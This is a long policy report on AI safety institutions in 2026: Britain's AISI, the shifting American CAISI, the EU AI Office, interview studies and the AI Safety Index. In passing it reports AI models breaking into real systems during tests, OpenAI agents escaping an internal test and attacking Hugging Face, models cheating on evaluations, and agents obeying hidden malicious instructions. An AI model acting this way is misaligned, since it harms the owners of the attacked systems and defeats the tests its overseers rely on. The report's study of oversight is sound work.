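In November the institute influenced the Prime Minister. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned him about AI companies using AI to build their next models. They wrote that "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for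 much more capable systems. They concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they described themselves as "highly uncertain" about this.

AISI's measurements gave the warning some support. The length of hacking task that AI could complete unaided had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This is a rise from about 2.8-fold growth a year to more than fivefold. The trend covers only hacking tasks, so it is indirect evidence about whether AI can do the research needed to improve itself.

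Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also said that AISI would publish proposed standards for the G20 to discuss. He was responding not only to the letter but also to a cyber attack the week before, which had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline and which officials suspected AI had assisted. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the letter and the attack to make the prime minister truly concerned.

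Other governments use AISI's methods more than its findings. Ten countries have created similar bodies, often with British help, and several of them use Inspect, the free software AISI wrote for testing models. The institute has been less helpful to Parliament. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked in July for a meeting and heard nothing definite until September, when AISI proposed a date on which MPs would be away. Ministers control the institute's budget and labs control its access to models, but a committee of MPs can only write letters, so a busy director has little reason to prioritise the committee's requests.

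### Testing by consent

AISI tests models before release only when developers agree, and it had trouble getting access from the start. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for the early tests meant to be central to its work.

Access to models then improved. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. A month later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, a government spokesperson replied, without denying the report, that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6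 Astra before its public release.

Later in September the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Its access therefore depends on a foreign government as well as on the companies, and it could lose that access however good its testers' work is.

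AISI depends on developers' consent, which limits what it can know. They do not tell its researchers how they train and build their top models. If a model breaks out of a test, AISI can describe what happened but cannot check whether badly designed training tasks taught the model to cheat, as Anthropic suspected in its own case. The directors' warning about self-improvement must also rest partly on what companies choose to disclose about their use of AI in research.

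Relying on developers for access to models may also limit what AISI says. A developer that dislikes a public report can refuse to share its next model, and the institute's managers know this without being threatened. Staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements. A columnist for Mint writes that staff privately discuss their concerns about new systems and that many want the government to intervene more.

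The institute sometimes publishes unwelcome results, such as those in its August 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions. Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents five days earlier, so the report did the company less harm than it would have otherwise. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld its later model in retaliation. But as long as access is voluntary, outsiders cannot rule out retaliation, and they may suspect that a mild AISI report was meant to protect the institute's access.

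### Should the tester become a regulator?

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but it had passed no such law by November 2026. Narayan said he would consider legislation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

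Some campaigners want AISI to become the regulator. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that its technical expertise makes it the natural choice to enforce a ban on developing AI smarter than people. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) favours a different body. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any power to demand a model, make companies report incidents or stop a dangerous release. It wants a separate regulator to hold such powers, while AISI supplies technical evidence and ministers decide how much risk the country should accept, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

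Separating AISI from the regulator would help keep the labs willing to talk to its advisers. An engineer can show an adviser a half-finished safeguard and ask what is wrong with it. If the adviser could also fine her company, its lawyers would probably stop her. This protection would be incomplete, because the labs would know that AISI's evidence might reach the regulator. A separate regulator would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as AISI, and if it could not hire enough of them, it would have to trust AISI's judgement or the companies' own.

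Parliament could also give AISI a right to test models without giving it any power to punish. The committee lists access and the power to stop a release as separate gaps, so legislators could grant access before they agree on the other power. The institute would then no longer have to please the companies, and it could keep its advisory role. This seems the best of the available options, though British law has limited reach because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Britain can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but a company might respond by releasing its models there late, and it would probably obey if the US government told it to withhold a model.

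Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents during an internal test. The MPs therefore want safeguards to apply while companies train and test their systems. An institute that first sees a model a few weeks before launch cannot check those safeguards, even with a legal right to the model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making AISI less dependent on the labs by giving it other work. It would help British firms that test AI for customers, define the tests that suppliers to critical infrastructure must pass, and develop ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. A power company can let testers examine the AI it has bought even when the White House objects to early access for foreigners. But ministers would learn little from such tests about the next generation of models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching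 AISI's technical staff, which these tasks could easily do.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union chose legal powers first. The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and tell the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2026.

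Hiring is harder for the AI Office than for AISI. Commission staff rules set pay by grade and normally require EU citizenship, so an American like Davies would ordinarily need an exception to join. Permanent officials usually enter through formal competitions, though the Commission can hire specialists on temporary contracts. The Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models, which makes up for some missing skills. But the Office's own staff still have to decide what the experts should look for and whether to trust their findings.

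AISI may also see a model by invitation before the AI Office can legally demand access, because the Act applies mainly to models that developers place on the European market. The Office has the advantage when a developer does not want to cooperate, since it can require access that AISI could only request. It can also publish an unfavourable conclusion without risking its access to the developer's next model.

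The EU's enforcement powers are too new to show which approach works better. A British regulator of the kind the MPs want would start with the same advantages as the Commission, but it would also have the same difficulty hiring unless Parliament exempted it from the pay and recruitment rules that AISI has had to negotiate exceptions to.

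## The American institute, 2023 to 2026: three names and changing leadership

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, most of which companies adopt voluntarily. The institute has less money than its British counterpart and lacks the European Commission's legal powers. It has changed its name twice and lost three directors, one of them after four days.

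| Name | Stated purpose | Leaders | Annual budget | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to June 2025 | Measure and reduce the risks of AI models | Elizabeth Kelly, February 2024 to February 2025 | $10 million at first | NIST |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Be industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI | Collin Burns, four days in April 2026; Chris Fall, April to July 2026; then Arvind Raman, acting | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | NIST; in about April 2026 the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it |
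| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), since autumn 2026 | The same, with "SI" in place of "AI" | Raman, acting | $10 million | NIST formally, the White House informally |

### A small institute in a standards agency

The wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* dates Kelly's appointment to February 2024 and the institute's first budget to March. Kelly wanted the institute to reduce the risks of AI models and promote watermarks that help people identify machine-made content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations of their major models. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested a model from each company before release, and NIST published the results.

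The American institute's budget does not pay for much testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts the British institute's staff at more than three times the American institute's. If the British institute has about 100 people, as one press count suggests, the American one has roughly 30. If each cost $200,000 a year, staff would take $6 million of the annual budget, leaving $4 million for computing power and everything else.

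Kelly left in February 2025, within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office, and later joined Anthropic. According to press reports that month, NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with little job protection. Almost everyone at a one-year-old institute is a recent hire, so the threat alone may have persuaded some of its staff to look for other work. It is unclear how many left.

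### Industry becomes the user

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". Lutnick was changing the institute's purpose more than its powers, because it had never been able to limit innovators. It wrote voluntary guidance and tested models with their makers' consent.

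NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that the new purpose was to serve as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Companies needed a single contact because a lab worried about what its model knows about both pathogens and hacking might otherwise have to approach several departments, each with its own lawyers and security rules.

The change also made companies the centre's main users, although the public bears much of the risk if a test misses something. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If a foreign regulator asked whether an American model was dangerous enough to restrict, the centre's testers might know the answer, but the centre would also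 have a duty to argue against burdensome restrictions.

The centre's evaluations must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons, which the old institute also worked on. This puts dangers that testers can show today ahead of those that may come with later models, such as AI systems escaping control. That is a sensible way to spend $10 million, but the centre could be late to notice a new kind of danger.

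The centre also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before the government buys it. This user's needs are easier to identify because a buyer wants to know whether a product works and is secure, and has no reason to prefer a favourable evaluation.

In September 2026 Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". By the end of that month NIST had retitled its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*, and by 12 October the centre had its third name. The opening sentence of its mission stayed the same except that "SI" replaced "AI". The reform was in name only, but it may confuse people, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI much smarter than people, while the centre's guidance on "SI" also covers ordinary chatbots.

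### The international network's new name

The Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. By spring 2026 the group had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, so the network's old name no longer matched those of two leading members' institutes.

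The network's new name refers to measurement but not to its purpose. That may help the network survive, because governments that disagree about the dangers of AI can still compare how they test it. The members have continued to work together and published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI. But two governments can get the same test result and disagree about whether to act on it, and the new name does not commit them to resolving that disagreement.

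### Four days, three months and an acting director

Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The White House could fairly have worried about a former Anthropic employee judging models from Anthropic and its rivals, but officials knew where he had worked when they chose him, and he could have stepped aside from tests of Anthropic's models.

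His removal probably made the job harder to fill. Anyone who gives up a lab's pay to take it must now consider that they could be removed within a week because of a quarrel between the president and their former employer.

Fall took over the same month. He had been a senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*). Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited public reports that the White House had forced Fall out. The department's account is plausible, since Fall already worked there and it needed someone quickly after removing Burns.

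Raman, the director of NIST, had been there for only three weeks when he also became acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but the centre still had none on 8 November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. An acting director with a much larger agency to run has little time to argue with a cabinet secretary on behalf of 30 people.

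### The halt in published evaluations

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It required the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

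The government has a plausible reason for keeping some results secret, since a hostile state may use a detailed account of what a model can attack to choose which model to steal or imitate. But testers can publish a general result and leave out the method, as the British institute did with Anthropic's Mythos. The American order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with AI developers and researchers. The government might therefore find a weakness in a company's model and not tell the company.

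Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the centre to work alongside it. He argued that published findings help outside researchers and show American businesses where Chinese models are unsafe. Budd belongs to Trump's party and agreed with the aim of the order, so readers of his letter could not dismiss his complaint as hostility to the president.

The centre still published some assessments. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that this new Chinese model was probably the most capable model that anyone can download. It was about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model released five months earlier. Later in July the centre and the British institute published a joint test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

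Some work on foreign models therefore seems to have continued despite the halt. The public lost little information about American models, because the evaluations of named models that NIST listed under the centre's second name were of Chinese systems. Results about American models had appeared in 2024, under the first name. Customers could not learn from the centre which of two American chatbots was safer, either before or after June.

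Even the reports on Chinese models had become narrower. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained in August that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing these results. The main findings on GLM-5.2 covered its abilities, safeguards and security but not propaganda.

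AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This is truer of its evaluations of particular models than of its guidance. By the middle of that month NIST had issued the centre's advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI, which the summer's break-ins had made urgent. On 24 November NIST asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Guidance is useful to careful companies, but it doesn't embarrass any company, because outsiders can learn how a particular company's model did only from a published evaluation.

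### What survived the changes

The American centre's leaders kept changing, which on Schein's reasoning should have weakened its culture, but some of the technical work lasted.

The clearest survivor is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute set up on 20 November 2024 and chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

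- the Defense Department, including the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The taskforce lets agencies combine knowledge that none of them has alone. If a model explains how to process uranium, an AI tester may be unable to judge whether the answer is dangerous, because the facts needed to check it are secret. A scientist at an Energy Department laboratory can judge the answer but may not know how to get past the model's safeguards to obtain it. People who have worked together once can also do so again much faster.

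By May 2026 the taskforce included more than 10 agencies. This is good evidence that it survived a change of president and a change of name, though having more members does not show that they run more tests. The June order assigned the new cyber benchmarks to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The NSA and CISA had been in the taskforce from the beginning and may bring some of its methods to the work, but the centre lost the lead on a subject it had been coordinating.

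The agreements with labs also lasted, though the centre renegotiated earlier ones to fit Lutnick's instructions. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. In May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the new agreements, without explanation. The centre may have kept the companies' cooperation, but outsiders now find it harder to learn what they agreed to.

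Changes among the technical staff are harder to trace. Two people told Transformer in July that the centre was still testing frontier models much as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who had once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety. By early October he had joined OpenAI's board, presumably after leaving the government, since testing the company's models while on its board would be a conflict of interest. AP mentions other departures but doesn't say how many. A group of 30 can lose everything it knows about a particular kind of test when one person leaves.

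Some of the old subjects have survived too. In its first two years the institute published two drafts of guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The November 2026 draft covers "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a person. Testers might ask, for example, how much further a novice gets in growing a dangerous microbe with a chatbot than with an ordinary search engine. The centre has worked on this question under all three names, which suggests that Wilson was right to study what front-line staff do each day rather than an agency's official goal.

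There is less evidence that the centre's work still affects the labs. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The centre may have found fewer weaknesses or reported them privately, but outsiders cannot tell which because its evaluations are secret.

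### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the White House said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown a need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. In November two former officials told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

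Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run such bodies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected to treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive to decide in secret. He thought this would overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

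Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Events earlier in 2026 support their view about influence. The centre seems to have tested a model days before the administration decided to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Yet the evaluations had little effect, according to Transformer. Politico named seven officials who gave input when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none worked at the centre. Fall did not meet Anthropic and administration officials for technical talks until the following Monday. A tester with an office near the president's staff might at least have corrected a misunderstanding before they decided.

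Being close to political leaders does not necessarily ruin a testing body. Jade Leung advised the British prime minister while she was chief technology officer of the British institute, and the institute kept publishing. Publication protects the testers as well as the public, because a minister who misstates a finding can expect someone to check the statement against the report. No public evidence shows that the White House has altered any of the American centre's results, but the halt in publication would make any such change very hard to detect. The critics therefore have the stronger case while the halt lasts.

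The move also weakens the centre, because three people would be about a tenth of its staff and probably a much larger share of those who can settle a technical dispute or explain an old decision.

More money would have to come mainly from Congress. One bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, which would make the centre harder for a president to sideline. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. According to Transformer, some legislators have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department's main job of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing for danger. A larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, more than the British institute spends in a year.

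### The White House accord and who checks it

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit named the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

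The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as the designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor applying these standards should object to break-ins like those of the summer. But a model can do what its makers intended and still harm people, for instance if they designed it to keep lonely users talking for as long as possible.

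AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its announced tasks are to keep America ahead in the technology and to coordinate the government's dealings with companies, consumers and others. The announcement, as quoted by Hindustan Times, does not mention checking whether the companies keep their commitments.

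One member of the force, Andrew Ferguson, could provide a partial check because he chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission might have a case against a company that falsely told its customers that it followed the accord. It would have a much weaker case against a company that stopped taking part and said so.

The auditors will otherwise be the main outside check, and the companies can probably choose them. Suppose five auditors are available and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing a particular fault. The chance that at least one would miss it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A company that knows which auditors are lenient can hire one, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The results can therefore make the models look better than they are, even if few of the people involved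 are dishonest.

AP points out that the US highway safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The accord gives no government body equivalent duties for AI. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked AP what role government testing has left if companies evaluate themselves or hire others to do it.

The centre could answer him by giving several auditors the same model with known faults and publishing how many each one found. The Great American AI Act would partly provide for such checks by moving the centre out of NIST and having it license and oversee auditing organisations. The draft would require frontier companies to use a licensed auditor, but they could still ignore its recommendations.

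## Studies and ratings across AI companies

An auditor hired under the White House accord will see one company from the inside. Interview studies and ratings are less detailed but cover many companies, so they can show whether OpenAI's testers were unusual in having doubts about a launch but no power to delay it. Two interview studies suggest they were not, though the fieldwork is old for AI, dating from 2019 and about 2022, and neither study was designed to examine frontier labs.

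### Persuasion without authority

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations about "responsible AI", the effort to prevent harms such as biased decisions by software. The interviewees included engineers, lawyers and product managers, and 21 were based in the United States. Responsible AI was the whole job for 14 of them, and another 11 worked on it on top of their official jobs. Most described employers that acted only under outside pressure, especially bad publicity. Some interviewees used this to their advantage by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

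A few respondents had employers that made the work easier by including it in people's paid roles, reviewing systems during development, and letting staff take problems to senior management. Most respondents wanted a compulsory review before new features were released.

Rakova and colleagues also presented early findings to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. Several groups there wanted people at many levels of a company to be able to veto AI systems, with nobody able to overrule them. The participants had come because they already cared about the subject, so their proposal is better evidence of what such staff lack than of what would work. If dozens of people could each stop any product, a company might release very little.

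Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and conferences. Their interviewees found colleagues friendly and willing to help in principle. In practice, three things got in the way:

- Product managers controlled time and money, and resisted anything that might delay a launch.
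- Companies judged teams on measures such as revenue and monthly users, while the benefit of preventing a harm was hard to measure.
- Frequent reorganisations separated ethics staff from the people and knowledge they relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried.

Staff who cannot order a change have to persuade someone to make it. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". Another found out who was influential in a team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. These methods sometimes worked, but the results depended on who was present.

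They also depended on people staying in their jobs. If a researcher spends a year winning the trust of eight product managers, and each reorganisation moves half of those remaining elsewhere, she has two left after two reorganisations. The six newcomers have the same launch dates and no particular reason to listen to her. If the company had required her approval before a launch, they would have had to deal with her from their first day. This is a strong argument for giving safety staff formal authority, and it also explains how a reorganisation can weaken safety work without cutting any safety jobs.

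Persuasion also puts the risk on individuals. One interviewee, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw nothing to protect him. Several interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds ran greater risks, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines.

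Neither sample was random. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, though those with the most to lose may have stayed silent. Managers would probably have described the same companies differently. Academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of his company for racial bias in its algorithms, but he told the researchers that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because problems "rarely surface" in a well-managed company.

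The findings may not apply fully to frontier labs. Ali and colleagues interviewed people who worked at companies with at least about 6,000 employees, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had then. Safety staff at those labs have since gained official roles and written policies that tie some tests to releases. But the labs still reward launches and reorganise often. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026, whatever the reason, also gave their colleagues cause to think about personal risk.

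### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt to compare the labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, tests of the models and a survey that five companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas.

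Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each area and averaged the six results. The table shows the overall grades and those for two of the areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
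|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, missing the 2.3 needed for a C+ by only 0.02. If four experts graded each area, raising one expert's grade in one area from C to C+ would add 0.0125 to the overall score, so two such changes would have restored OpenAI's C+. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much too large for such changes to explain.

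A company's documents are good evidence of who has authority. If its rules let executives overrule safety reviewers, the reviewers don't have the final say, however well everyone behaves. The institute advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Documents are much weaker evidence of whether people follow the rules. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that its method may undervalue safety culture. In the survey, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework, while OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. Nobody outside the companies could check whether Google DeepMind was really ahead or OpenAI had applied a stricter standard to itself.

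News reports fill some of the gaps. Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but the institute found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Such reports exist mainly where somebody has talked to a journalist or gone to court, so a company whose staff are afraid to speak could look better than one whose staff speak freely.

The break-ins of 2026 showed that a high rank did not guarantee careful testing. The three top-ranked companies all had models that broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's first incident and Google's happened before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but neither company had disclosed anything by then, and Anthropic had not noticed its own. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, and its agents attacked Hugging Face about five weeks after the cut-off. This doesn't prove that the ranking was wrong, since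 a company might report no break-ins only because it never tests its models' hacking skills or doesn't look through its records.

A company's score can also fall because it publishes less, even if its conduct stays the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' transparency about their models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. It is reasonable to lower a company's score for secrecy, since secrecy stops outsiders from checking its conduct, but a low score does not prove that the conduct is dangerous.

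### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the index penalises open models. It publishes its models' weights, the files that let anyone run and alter them, so its customers can add the safety controls they need. It told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was also a risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of its panellists share its concerns.

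Mistral is partly right. One indicator covers whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. Preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the model. Two others measure whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The institute counts both as "information sharing", but a company could publish everything it knows and still decline to do either.

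However, these indicators cannot explain most of Mistral's result. Mistral also failed on safety frameworks and governance, and it could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without changing how it releases its models.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of this dispute. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker of how models behave when they work as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate. One Nvidia model followed malicious instructions hidden in the material it read in 94.3 per cent of cases, against 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Mistral's customers can add their own controls, but many will use a model without doing so.

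The tracker also shows how much a single grade for a company can leave out. In another test, Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to get a good score in 62.8 per cent of cases, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 per cent, the best result. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, has also chaired the OpenAI board's safety committee, so a repeat of that test by someone else would be worthwhile. Even a reliable result would describe the model and not the company's staff. It would not show, for example, whether they fixed a fault because a tester spoke up or because a customer complained.

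### Counting safety staff

AI companies rarely publish the number of people who work on safety, though it seems a simpler measure of their priorities. The Future of Life Institute asked each company roughly how many technical staff were on its safety research teams. Z.ai answered "10+" for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers.

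Outsiders therefore have to estimate how many people work on AI safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called her count "a rough estimate". In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, estimated how many staff it had lost, but he counted only people working on AGI safety.

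The share of a lab's staff who work on safety depends on which roles are counted. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 50 study how to control future models and another 50 build filters against misuse. Its safety share is 10 per cent if the people building filters are included and 5 per cent if they are not. If the lab then grows to 3,000 technical staff and doubles both groups, it can truthfully announce that it has twice as many safety staff, though their share has fallen by a third.

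A headcount also doesn't measure authority. It would count a researcher who can stop a launch the same as one who can only raise concerns about it, and it would have missed the 11 volunteers whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed. A sudden fall in headcount is more informative, but some people may have moved to teams with other names. The companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing yearly figures using a fixed definition of safety staff, along with the number who left.

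### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees can reduce their personal risk by speaking up together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, staff from several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs, and included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI for another company.

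Employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that these tools were for slowing development if that ever became necessary. The employees did not ask their companies to slow down straight away, so CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated their request.

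Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players who would all gain by cooperating but each fear being the only one to do so. That fear was a good reason to ask the government for help. A lab could agree to a limit without trusting its rivals if it could verify that they had slowed too.

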